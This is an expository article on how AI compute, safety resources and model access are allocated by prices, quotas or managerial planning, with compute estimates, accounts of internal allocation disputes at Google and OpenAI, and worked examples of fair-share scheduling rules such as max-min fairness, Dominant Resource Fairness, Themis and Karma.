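# Allocating AI compute, safety resources and model access by markets, quotas or central planning

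## What is scarce, and what an allocation mechanism must do

Allocating AI compute means dividing a limited stock of processing capacity among the companies, teams and tasks that compete for it. AI developers need this capacity to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' requests, and they cannot do as much of each as they would like. The staff and money that go into making AI systems safe are also scarce, and so is access to the most capable models. These resources can be allocated by prices, fixed shares or the decision of a single authority, and most real arrangements combine these methods.

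An allocation mechanism is a rule that determines who gets how much based on what participants report, bid or request. It can be as formal as an auction or as informal as a weekly meeting where managers argue over who gets chips.

### Compute, safety resources and model access

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. People count it in chips, in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in operations. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Because chips differ in speed, the research organisation Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100,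 so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak capacity, so a chip waiting on a failed job counts as much as a busy one.

An hour of chip time allocated to one team is unavailable to every other team, which makes it what economists call a rival good. Chip time also cannot be stored, so any hours a chip sits idle are lost.

Safety resources are the staff, money, compute and model access used to make AI systems safe or to test whether they are. These inputs are rival too, since an engineer who spends the day testing a model for dangerous behaviour is not building a product that day. But once a team publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use it without leaving less for anyone else, so the company that paid for the work gets only part of the benefit.

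Access to a trained model is scarce even though whoever holds the file can copy it almost for free, because each answer takes chip time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described how server capacity at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell behind demand and left paying customers with usage limits and outages. Developers also withhold access where they fear misuse. More chips would loosen the usage limits but would not help an applicant whom the developer does not trust. Access can itself be a safety resource, because outsiders need it to test a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams.

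### How much compute the developers have, and where it goes

For the five developers with the most compute, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
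| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch has to estimate from electrical power, spending and the known size of data centres. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is therefore uncertain. DeepMind and Meta's lab are even harder to estimate because their parent companies divide enormous fleets of chips between the lab and other businesses, and outsiders can only guess at each lab's share.

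OpenAI has disclosed the most about its compute. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, Epoch estimates that computing power grew roughly 17-fold over the two years. This growth has not ended the shortage. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Yet Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published that October, still described customer demand as exceeding the compute available.

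Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute. The world total was about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to service. The rest runs, among other things, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. No single office decides how to divide compute between frontier AI and other uses.

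Within a developer, the broadest choice is how to split compute between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running finished models, here mostly for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate relies on investor documents seen by journalists, which included projections for the last quarter, and on Epoch's assumption that research costs "amortized over multiple years" were spread over two. For 2025, Epoch puts the two uses at roughly equal shares. TechSpot reported from OpenAI's accounts that the company spent $19.18 billion on R&D that year, against a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, but these figures don't show how compute was split because R&D spending covers more than compute.

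Anthropic leans further towards research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. At most 27% went to serving customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier.

Most research compute goes to experiments, to generating training data and to models that are never released, rather than to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' R&D compute spending with the cost of those final runs. They divided the operations in each run by the number a chip completes per hour in practice, then multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024,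 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and it drops to about 12% without that model's family. Final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending, though still a minority, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Whoever allocates research compute therefore has to choose among many projects before anyone knows which will work.

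Anthropic counted 6% of its AI R&D compute as safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), but noted that safety research tends to need less compute than training large models. The share also depends on what counts as safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose classifying anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, though they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Under their rule, Anthropic's safety share for the same week could be lower than 6%.

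Compute also costs more than salaries. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for inference. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else. These figures are based on press reports from before the year's accounts closed.

### Opportunity cost and marginal value

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best alternative use given up. It can be high even when spending does not change. Several of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, so an extra experiment on those chips may add nothing to the bill but still displaces other work. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, argues that developers dislike moving compute from training to customers because they expect today's models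 to look poor within a year and would be giving up a better model.

Marginal value is how much one more unit contributes to the user's goal. It usually falls as a user gets more, because people do the most useful things first. Suppose a company has six blocks of chips for a week and two teams that want them. The table gives made-up values for each successive block, in millions of dollars.

| Block | Worth to the serving team | Worth to the research team |
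|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 8 | 2 |
| Fourth | 7 | 1 |
| Fifth | 6 | 0 |
| Sixth | 4 | 0 |

Allocating blocks one at a time, each to the team that would gain more from it, works better than asking which team matters more. This gives research one block and serving five, for a total of 52 million, and moving a block between the teams cannot raise that total. The serving team would produce more with all six blocks than the research team would, but giving it all six yields only 44 million.

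In practice nobody has such a table. Each team has some idea of its own column, managers see neither column directly, and even the person who proposes an experiment is partly guessing at its value. Economists use the term "private information" for what a participant knows and the decision-maker does not, and mechanisms differ in large part in how they handle it.

### Price, quota and plan

A start-up that rents chips by the hour from a cloud company at the going rate takes part in allocation by price. In the example, at a price of 5.5 million per block, the serving team would buy five blocks and the research team one. Demand would then equal the six blocks available, so 5.5 million is a market-clearing price. No one would have to see both columns to reach this allocation. However, a team with a valuable project but no money in its budget would get nothing.

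A quota is an amount that an administrator or a formula assigns to a user without a sale. A university that grants every research group 500 chip-hours a month is using quotas. Quotas are easy to understand and let people plan ahead, and equal quotas can be set without knowing anything about users' projects. But they waste resources. In the research and serving example, giving each team three blocks yields 46 million. Moving the research team's third block to the serving team would add 5 million, because the block is worth 2 million to the research team and 7 million to the serving team.

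Under central planning, one authority decides all uses by its own ranking of goals, as when a chief executive reserves a company's chips for its next flagship model until training is finished. A planner who knew the whole table would reach 52 million without charging anyone, but one who relies on the teams' word can be misled. If the research team claims that its first three blocks are worth 12, 11 and 10 million, an honest planner who believes it will hand over all three. The company is then back at 46 million, while the team gains 7 million of value from the two extra blocks. At a price of 5.5 million per block, the team would have to pay 11 million for those two blocks, so it would have no reason to exaggerate.

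Real organisations rarely use only one type of allocation mechanism. Anthropic buys its compute in a market that its prospectus calls "intensely competitive" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Inside the company, its own software, rather than a market, assigns workloads to different makes of chip, and the prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware noted that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

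SpaceX both uses its compute to train its own models and rents it to a competitor. Its prospectus, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 at one of its data centres while renting capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google divides its compute in a similar way on a larger scale, with about half of its machine-learning compute going to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI. These arrangements are risky for Anthropic as a buyer, because its main suppliers also build competing models and may put their own needs first when chips run short.

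Customers also face a mixture of allocation mechanisms, since a monthly subscription has both a price and a usage limit, which is a quota. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* expected markets to eventually deal with the shortage by raising the price.

### How to judge a mechanism

The most obvious test is whether the resource reaches its most valuable use. A common yardstick is Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. This is a weaker standard than it sounds. If the teams in the example cannot pay each other, three blocks each is Pareto efficient, and so is giving all six to the serving team, since any change takes something of value from someone. Once payments are possible, the equal split fails the test. The research team's third block is worth 2 million to it and 7 million to the serving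 team, so both would gain if the serving team bought it for 4 million. Comparing allocations by total value is a more demanding test, but it requires valuing a customer's answer and an experiment in the same unit.

People may still find an efficient allocation unfair. Some will say that equal claims deserve equal shares, and others that those who paid for the chips should get priority. Whoever designs the mechanism has to take a side, openly or not. Fairness also matters in practice inside a company, where a team that expects to lose every contest for resources may stop proposing projects.

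A mechanism that relies on participants' reports works badly if they gain by misreporting, whether by exaggerating their needs or by hiding them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers may "gain insight" into its compute requirements and use that knowledge to compete with it. A buyer in that position has reason to conceal its needs even when disclosing them would help the supplier plan.

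How fast a mechanism has to react depends on the decision. Anthropic links the recent rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, before it could know what demand would be. When demand exceeds that capacity, the company buys short-term compute at a higher cost per unit. A scheduler inside a data centre can move a small job within minutes, but constantly reassigning chips will interrupt long training runs.

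Finally, a mechanism may leave out effects on people who have no part in the decision. These costs and benefits are called externalities, and the price does not include them. Suppose the research team's second block is worth 5 million to the company and would also produce a safety finding worth 4 million to other developers. Its full value is 9 million, so it should replace the serving team's fifth block, which is worth 6 million. At a price of 5.5 million, the research team will still not buy it. A chief executive who looks only at the company's own accounts will not assign it either, unless someone outside the company pays the difference or requires the work.

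## Allocation by management inside AI companies

As far as outsiders can tell, AI companies mostly use central planning to divide compute among their teams. Managers assign chips to projects and revise the assignments every few weeks or months.

### The planning cycle at Google

The most detailed public account of such a system comes from Google. In *Quota Marketplace*, Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) describe how the company traditionally divided its accelerators and how an internal market has replaced that method for part of the fleet. They built the market, so they have a reason to stress the older method's faults, but they also know that method first-hand.

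Under the older method, each business unit has its own goals, accounts and pool of chips. Every quarter or half-year, planners assess how much compute the units and their teams will need, decide which needs come first and set the size of each pool. Each pool's administrators then assign its chips to teams. The pools are called static because little changes until the next assessment.

Google has several generations of accelerators spread over at least a hundred data centres, so planners must allocate each combination of chip type and location separately. This variety also makes it hard to judge which team made the best use of its share, since one may have had newer chips than another.

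The plan starts to go out of date immediately. New chips arrive every day, often earlier or later than expected, and managers may take chips back at short notice when customer traffic jumps. Teams also need extra compute for a demonstration or a conference deadline. A team that runs short asks its administrator, who has to find another team to take chips from. Giving every team enough for its busiest week would require far more chips than Google has.

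Google kept spare chips so it could respond quickly to surges, but they did little work the rest of the time. Chips that arrived before a business unit was due to receive them also did little work. Google could not charge the unit before the agreed date, and it did not lend the chips to important jobs in the meantime because taking them back was slow. Teams also had trouble using idle chips in other units' pools. In one large static pool, an average of a quarter of the capacity was idle.

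Better forecasts would only partly solve this, because nobody has all the information the plan requires. Top managers know which products and models matter most to the company, but they usually do not know whether a particular job could wait a week, run in another data centre or use older chips. The engineers know this, but they cannot judge whether the job matters more than one in another business unit. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole economies.

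Suppose two teams each request 1,000 chips for the quarter. One needs them for three weeks before a customer demonstration, and the other can do its work at any time in the following two months. The same 1,000 chips could serve both, but a planner who sees only the requests will conclude that the teams need 2,000. Even the engineers may not know in January what they will want in March, because the result of one experiment determines what they try next.

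### Disputes over compute at Google

Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, interviewed Google's chief executive in October 2026 about whether to sell compute to cloud customers or use it for research. Pichai said the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that the company could develop frontier models. According to Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*, Google's business units still plan from forecasts, customers' requirements and existing contracts, but Google DeepMind's needs come first. They all share a supply that Google determined well in advance, and Pichai said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that today's compute is the result of decisions he made in 2024.

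Giving DeepMind priority still leaves open which of its researchers get the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported on conflicts over this in October 2026, in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. In 2024 Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, who became a co-lead of its Gemini models. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards, and *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leadership confirmed the move in a public post. The timing suggests that the cut played a part, but the Journal does not quote Shazeer on his reasons.

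The Journal's other claims about disputes inside Google come from unnamed sources, who said that Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal process to move compute to projects he considers important. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until he took a chairman role in August, had complained of too little compute for long-term research. His complaint is compatible with Pichai's account, since the lab can get priority for the chips and still use nearly all of them for its next model.

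Several former employees have described the same pressure under their own names. In *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, Andrew Dai recalled that Gemini could not tell from photographs of a board game who was winning. He wanted to work on this weakness but concluded that he would not get enough compute for it at Google, so he left to found a start-up. Dai said that Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run in 2024, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Researchers who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini.

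Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that some researchers at the top labs work on language models against their own interests because they would otherwise have no accelerators. He and Dai both later worked at start-ups, and researchers who were happy with their allocation had less reason to talk to a reporter. Google told Bloomberg that it has a rigorous process for balancing the needs of current customers and users with long-term research. The former employees' complaint is about where managers strike that balance, so Google's statement does not contradict it.

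### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter in 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Between the quarterly meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, or GPU capacity beyond their budget. Kahn's half-dozen unnamed sources said that senior managers routinely refused such requests from one safety team. They also said that the team later lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share, though one source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

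By the end of 2025, OpenAI's research managers were reviewing priorities more often. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank a spreadsheet of about 300 projects and allocate compute to reflect the ranking. Even a full 40-hour week of review would allow only about eight minutes per project. Chen also said that people are "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for GPUs.

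OpenAI's best-documented reallocation of compute came from closing Sora, its video-generation app. The company launched the app in September 2025, announced its closure in March 2026, and withdrew it on 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI wanted the compute partly for coding and business products that would run on its next model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.

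It is unclear how much compute the closure freed. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the videos cost $15 million a day. That would be about $5.5 billion a year, and OpenAI's entire cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, so the estimate may be high or describe a peak.

OpenAI considered more than compute when it closed Sora. The company was concentrating on business customers ahead of a possible stock market listing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026). Some employees had been surprised at how many resources Sora received, because they thought demand was weak. The closure also ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney. The decision may not be final, as the news site The Information has since reported on *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

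Other OpenAI executives have described similar choices. According to the April report in Hindustan Times, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects the company was not pursuing because it lacked compute. Greg Brockman, the president, named a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems as the top two priorities. He said OpenAI did not have enough compute even for those two, according to an unofficial transcript on Versolexis.

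Much less is known about Anthropic and Meta. When Anthropic tightened its usage limits in the spring of 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of its coding tool Claude Code, wrote that the company was prioritizing customers who use its own products and its interface for software developers. He did not say how Anthropic weighs customers against research. At Meta, managers debated whether to give chips to Anthropic and decided against it for now, according to unnamed people quoted in the October report in Hindustan Times.

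### How teams respond to a planner

A team has a clear incentive to exaggerate when its share depends directly on its request. Suppose an administrator divides 100 chips between two teams in proportion to their requests, and each team needs 60. If both ask for 60, each gets 50 and is 10 short. If one asks for 120 instead, it gets about 67, which is 7 more than it needs, and the other gets about 33, which is 27 too few.

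The honest team will soon start exaggerating too. Under this rule, a team gets its 60 chips only by asking for one and a half times as much as the other team. If one asks for 60, the other should ask for 90, the first should then ask for 135, and so on without limit. The administrator cannot fix this by cutting every request in half, because the shares depend only on the ratio between the requests. The administrator also can no longer judge from the requests what each team needs.

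Teams have reason to keep chips they don't currently need. An engineer who returns 20 chips in a quiet month may not get them back in a busy one, and an administrator who sees chips sitting idle may assign the team fewer next time. Sivan and colleagues call this a "use-it-or-lose-it" problem. The simplest way for a team to protect its allocation is to run experiments that hardly matter, so high utilization does not prove that a company is using its compute well.

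Teams can also lobby the planner directly. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed the time and effort that employees spend trying to sway decisions in their own favour. The company loses that effort and may also make worse decisions, because employees choose what information to pass on. Milgrom and Roberts argued that a company can gain by limiting its managers' discretion or their contact with the people who want something from them. For compute, that could mean fixed quotas for some teams, or a rule against reopening the plan before the next review. The drawback is that managers will sometimes ignore a good argument.

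Chen's remark about backroom deals suggests that such lobbying is common at OpenAI, though it does not show how much time the lobbying takes. Researchers can also seek more compute by threatening to leave. Anna Goldie told Bloomberg that Google had offered her more compute to dissuade her from founding a start-up, according to the Los Angeles Times. She left anyway, but other researchers may conclude from such an offer that being able to leave will get them more compute than a good proposal will.

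Managers create a further problem when they rescue teams that overspend. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" around 1980, in his work on shortages in socialist economies. State-owned firms that lost money could expect subsidies, tax relief or easy credit from the government, so they had little reason to economise and their demand for materials was almost unlimited. Managers at an AI company could produce the same effect if they granted extra compute between budget meetings to every team that ran out.

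It is hard to refuse more money to a project that is already under way, as Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. For example, a team might budget $40 million for a training run that will be worth $50 million when complete, then reveal after spending the money that it needs another $30 million. A manager who had known the full cost of $70 million would not have approved the run. But the first $40 million is gone, and another $30 million now buys a result worth $50 million, so the manager should pay. A team that foresees this can understate its needs at the start. To prevent that, managers would have to be willing to abandon some runs that are still worth finishing.

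Planners can make the opposite mistake and penalise teams for being efficient, which economists call the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman's 1980 paper *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* models a firm that earns a bonus *b* for each unit it produces above its target. The planner then raises the next target by a fraction *λ* of the excess, so an extra unit today reduces the firm's later bonuses. If the firm discounts the future at a rate *r* per period, the net reward for that unit is *b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*). With a discount rate of 5% and a target that rises by half the excess, the firm keeps one eleventh of the bonus.

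If a team rewrites its code so that a job needs 80 chips instead of 100, and the administrator then cuts its quota to 80, someone else gets the chips that the team's work freed. Managers could reward the saving by letting the team keep the freed chips for a year, but then a more urgent project couldn't use them.

### The case for planning

Planning works best when a project needs a whole cluster at once. Suppose five teams each hold 20 chips and would use them for a project worth $10 million, while a training run worth $100 million needs all 100 chips. The run is worth $50 million more than the five projects together. But if the teams owned their chips, any one of them could block the run by refusing to sell. If each team held out for $25 million, the chips would cost more than the run is worth, at $125 million, so the run would not go ahead. A manager can reassign all 100 chips in one decision.

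Milgrom and Roberts made a more general version of this argument in their 1992 textbook *Economics, Organization and Management*. They favoured central direction where a manager already knows roughly how the pieces must fit together and where failing to fit them together would do more harm than other mistakes. A large training run meets both conditions, since engineers know that it needs many connected chips at the same time, and most of a cluster is no use if the run needs all of it. The same reasoning could justify Google's decision to pause research projects in 2024, which lost some researchers a quarter's work but let the company concentrate its chips on one large run. Outsiders cannot tell whether the gain outweighed the loss, because Google has not published the value of either.

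A planner can also fund work that no team would buy from its own budget. Pichai's choice to forgo cloud revenue is one example. Another is OpenAI's early work on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Chen said this was an unpopular bet at the time because existing training methods were still producing good results. A product team with a quarterly target would have had little reason to contribute to it.

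The results of allocation by management depend heavily on the judgement of a few people. Ioannis Antonoglou, a former DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that he had regarded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, as the next frontier. The method later became central to reasoning models. He felt that Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training, where reinforcement learning is used, and he left in 2024 to found a company. If many groups inside Google had been able to buy compute, he might have found another one willing to fund this work.

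Planning also lets managers close a product or start a project without first asking every team to bid for compute. Fixed quotas are predictable, which matters most to teams that serve customers, because customers notice every interruption. However, the power to move chips quickly makes quotas less reliable. If Brin does override Google's formal process, as the Journal's unnamed sources claim, he may well send compute to better projects, but every team that sees him do it has more reason to hoard chips and lobby him directly.

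## Fair-share rules for dividing a cluster

A company can also set quotas by formula. Managers still choose the formula, but a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, applies it to every new set of requests. The simplest formula, strict partitioning, gives every team the same number of chips regardless of need, which leaves some chips idle, as in Google's static pools.

### Max-min fairness

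Max-min fairness avoids this waste by passing on whatever a team does not want. It makes the smallest share as large as possible without giving anyone more than they asked for. Suppose three teams ask for 20, 50 and 80 chips in a cluster of 100. The scheduler works in steps:

1. It divides the 100 chips equally, which would give each team about 33.
2. The first team wants only 20, so it gets 20 and drops out.
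3. The scheduler divides the remaining 80 chips between the other two teams, 40 each.
4. Neither wants fewer than 40, so the result is 20, 40 and 40.

With more teams, the scheduler repeats the second and third steps until every remaining team wants at least an equal share of what is left. An early networking paper, *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer*, states the same rule as a formula. Each user receives min(*d*, *t*), where *d* is the user's demand and *t* is a common ceiling (40 in the example), set so that the whole resource is in use.

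Exaggerating its request does not help a team under this rule. If the third team asks for 200 chips, it still gets 40. If the first team asks for 50, it gets 33 and has no use for 13 of them. This makes the rule strategy-proof, unlike dividing chips in proportion to requests. But a team can gain by posing as two. If the third team splits into two that each ask for 40, they get about 27 chips each, or 53 together. Managers therefore have to control who counts as a team.

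They can also give teams different weights. If the third team has a weight of 3 and the other two have a weight of 1 each, the teams get 20, 20 and 60 chips. The formula does not set the weights, so teams that used to lobby for chips may lobby for a higher weight instead.

### Several resources at once

Jobs need processors, memory and network capacity as well as AI chips, in proportions that vary from job to job. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction it holds of any of the cluster's resources, and that resource is its dominant resource. The scheduler runs the next task for the user with the smallest dominant share.

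The slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* give the example of a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so B's dominant resource is processors.

| Next task goes to | A's share of memory | B's share of processors | Processors in use |
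|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/18 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4/18 | 3/9 | 4 |
| A | 8/18 | 3/9 | 5 |
| B | 8/18 | 6/9 | 8 |
| A | 12/18 | 6/9 | 9 |

The processors have now run out, and each user has two-thirds of its dominant resource. Another method adds up each user's fractions of all resources and equalises the totals. In another of the slides' examples, that method leaves one user with 43% of the processors and 43% of the memory, so it would be better off with half the cluster to itself.

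Ghodsi and colleagues had seen users cheat cruder rules. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran pointless loops to qualify. Markets can be manipulated too. If A and B each started with half of every resource and traded at market prices, they would leave less memory idle than under Dominant Resource Fairness. But B could raise its share of the processors from 55% to 60% by claiming that its tasks needed twice their actual memory.

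The rule is still in use. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) describes it as the theoretical basis for fair sharing in Kueue, an open-source program that queues jobs on computing clusters.

### Equalising delay

Equal shares do not guarantee equal progress on AI training jobs. *THEMIS* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) examines a GPU cluster at a large internet company, where the median task took about 3.75 hours. If the scheduler moves GPUs only when a task ends, a new project can wait a very long time. A job's speed also depends on which machines its GPUs are in. Suppose two jobs need four GPUs each, and the cluster has two machines with four GPUs each. Dominant Resource Fairness may give each job two GPUs on each machine. If the GPUs within each job exchange a lot of data, both jobs will run more slowly than if each had a machine to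 itself.

Operators of GPU clusters told Mahajan and colleagues that frustrated groups sometimes tried to buy their own hardware. Their scheduler, Themis, therefore aims to make sharing at least as fast for every project as having a small cluster of its own. It measures this with the ratio

ρ = *T*<sub>shared</sub> / *T*<sub>alone</sub>

where *T*<sub>shared</sub> is the project's total running time on the shared cluster, including waiting, and *T*<sub>alone</sub> is its running time on a private cluster 1/*N* the size, if *N* projects share. A project that would need 10 days on its own quarter of the cluster but takes 15 on the shared one has a ρ of 1.5. Themis tries to bring the highest values of ρ down, ideally to 1 or less.

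Projects hold GPUs on leases. When leases expire, Themis offers the free GPUs to the projects with the highest ρ, and each submits a table of what its ρ would be with different sets of those GPUs. Themis then finds the division that maximises the product of these projects' values of 1/ρ.

A project could otherwise win more GPUs by submitting false figures, so Themis uses a partial-allocation auction, which gives each winner only a fraction of what this division assigns it. The fraction is the product of the other bidders' values of 1/ρ, divided by what that product would have been if the winner had not bid. Suppose two new projects bid for eight identical GPUs and run faster in proportion to the number they get. The best division is four each. Without the first project, the second would have had all eight and run twice as fast, so the first keeps half of its four, or two GPUs. The second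 also keeps two. Mahajan and colleagues call the forfeited part a hidden payment. A project that exaggerates takes more from the others, which reduces the fraction it keeps.

The four leftover GPUs go to randomly chosen projects that were not in the auction, so that the GPUs do not sit idle. A project that loses an auction falls further behind, which raises its ρ and makes it more likely to win a later one.

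Mahajan and colleagues replayed workloads from a large company and reported that Themis was more than 2.25 times as fair as existing schedulers and used the cluster 5% to 250% more efficiently. But ρ measures only delay, so a routine experiment and a company's next flagship model count equally if sharing has slowed both by half.

Clusters with several generations of chips create another problem, because newer chips speed up some jobs much more than others. *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Mo, Xu and Lau, 2024) gives an example with one slow and one fast GPU. The fast one runs three users' jobs two, three and four times as fast as the slow one. If each user gets a third of each GPU, their combined speed is 4 times that of a single job on the slow GPU. If the first user instead gets the whole slow GPU and the others split the fast one equally, the combined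 speed rises to 4.5 and nobody is worse off. On a test cluster of 24 GPUs, the paper's scheduler completed up to 32% more training work than earlier schedulers designed for mixed chips. Like Themis, it ignores how much each job matters.

### Credits for giving up idle chips

A scheduler that recalculates max-min shares every hour can still treat teams unequally over a month, because it keeps no record of past allocations. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example in which three teams each contribute one chip to a shared cluster for three rounds. Two of the teams want two chips in every round. The third wants none in the first two rounds and six in the last. All three have the same total demand, but the first two teams each get 4 chip-rounds of use and the third gets only 1, because it receives no credit for giving up its chip in the first two rounds.

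*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses credits to track what each user gives up and borrows. In every round, each user can claim a guaranteed fraction of its fair share. Any guaranteed resources that users don't need go into a common pool, along with the resources not guaranteed to anyone. A user earns a credit when someone borrows a unit it gave up, and spends a credit for each unit it borrows from the pool. Every user also gets some free credits at the start and in each round.

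When users want more than the pool holds, Karma serves those with the most credits first. When the pool holds more than they want, Karma lends out units from the donors with the fewest credits first, so that those donors can earn credits. Users who took little earlier therefore get priority later, so they have much less reason to hold on to idle chips.

In the Karma paper's worked example, three users share six units of a resource over five rounds. The users have the same average demand, but recalculating max-min shares each round gives one user 10 units in total and another only 5. Under Karma, all three get 8. The key round is the fourth, when all three want more than their guaranteed unit. The user that took least in the earlier rounds has 11 credits, while the others have 6 and 7, so it receives all three units in the pool as well as its guaranteed one.

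Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma on computer memory, not AI chips, using demands from 100 customers of the database company Snowflake over 15 minutes. They compared how fast each customer's queries ran:

| Rule | Fastest customer's speed relative to the slowest's |
|---|---|
| Strict partitioning | 7.8 |
| Max-min fairness | 4.3 |
| Karma | 1.8 |

Karma and max-min fairness both used about 95% of the memory. Customers that had always claimed at least their fair share had 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of their demand met once they reported honestly. But Karma reallocated memory every second, and such frequent changes would interrupt training jobs on an AI cluster.

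Vuppalapati and colleagues also proved that overstating demand never increases the total amount a user can put to use. Understating demand can increase that total by up to 50%, but only if the user knows everyone's future demand. With 100 users, a user who guesses wrong could get about one-fiftieth of what they would have got by reporting honestly. The proofs cover only the version of Karma with no guaranteed share. Zahedi and Freeman note that in this version, users can sometimes get less than if they had kept their own resources.

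They propose a stricter standard, credit fairness, under which a team that lends chips has priority in getting the same number back. In their example, the third team would get all three chips in the last round, and every team would end with 3. But they prove that no rule that treats teams alike regardless of who they are can combine credit fairness, Pareto efficiency and full protection against misreporting. Their own rule, LendRecoup, gives up part of the protection. A team cannot gain in the current round by misreporting, but it may gain in later ones.

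### Two limits of chip-hour rules

A Karma credit can always be exchanged for the same amount of the resource, however many people want it. Sivan and colleagues, who built Google's internal market for chips, classify Karma as a chip-hour mechanism, a rule that gives teams rights to a certain amount of chip time and some freedom over when to use it, but doesn't have them report how much they value the chips. Sivan and colleagues proved two limits on what any such rule can guarantee.

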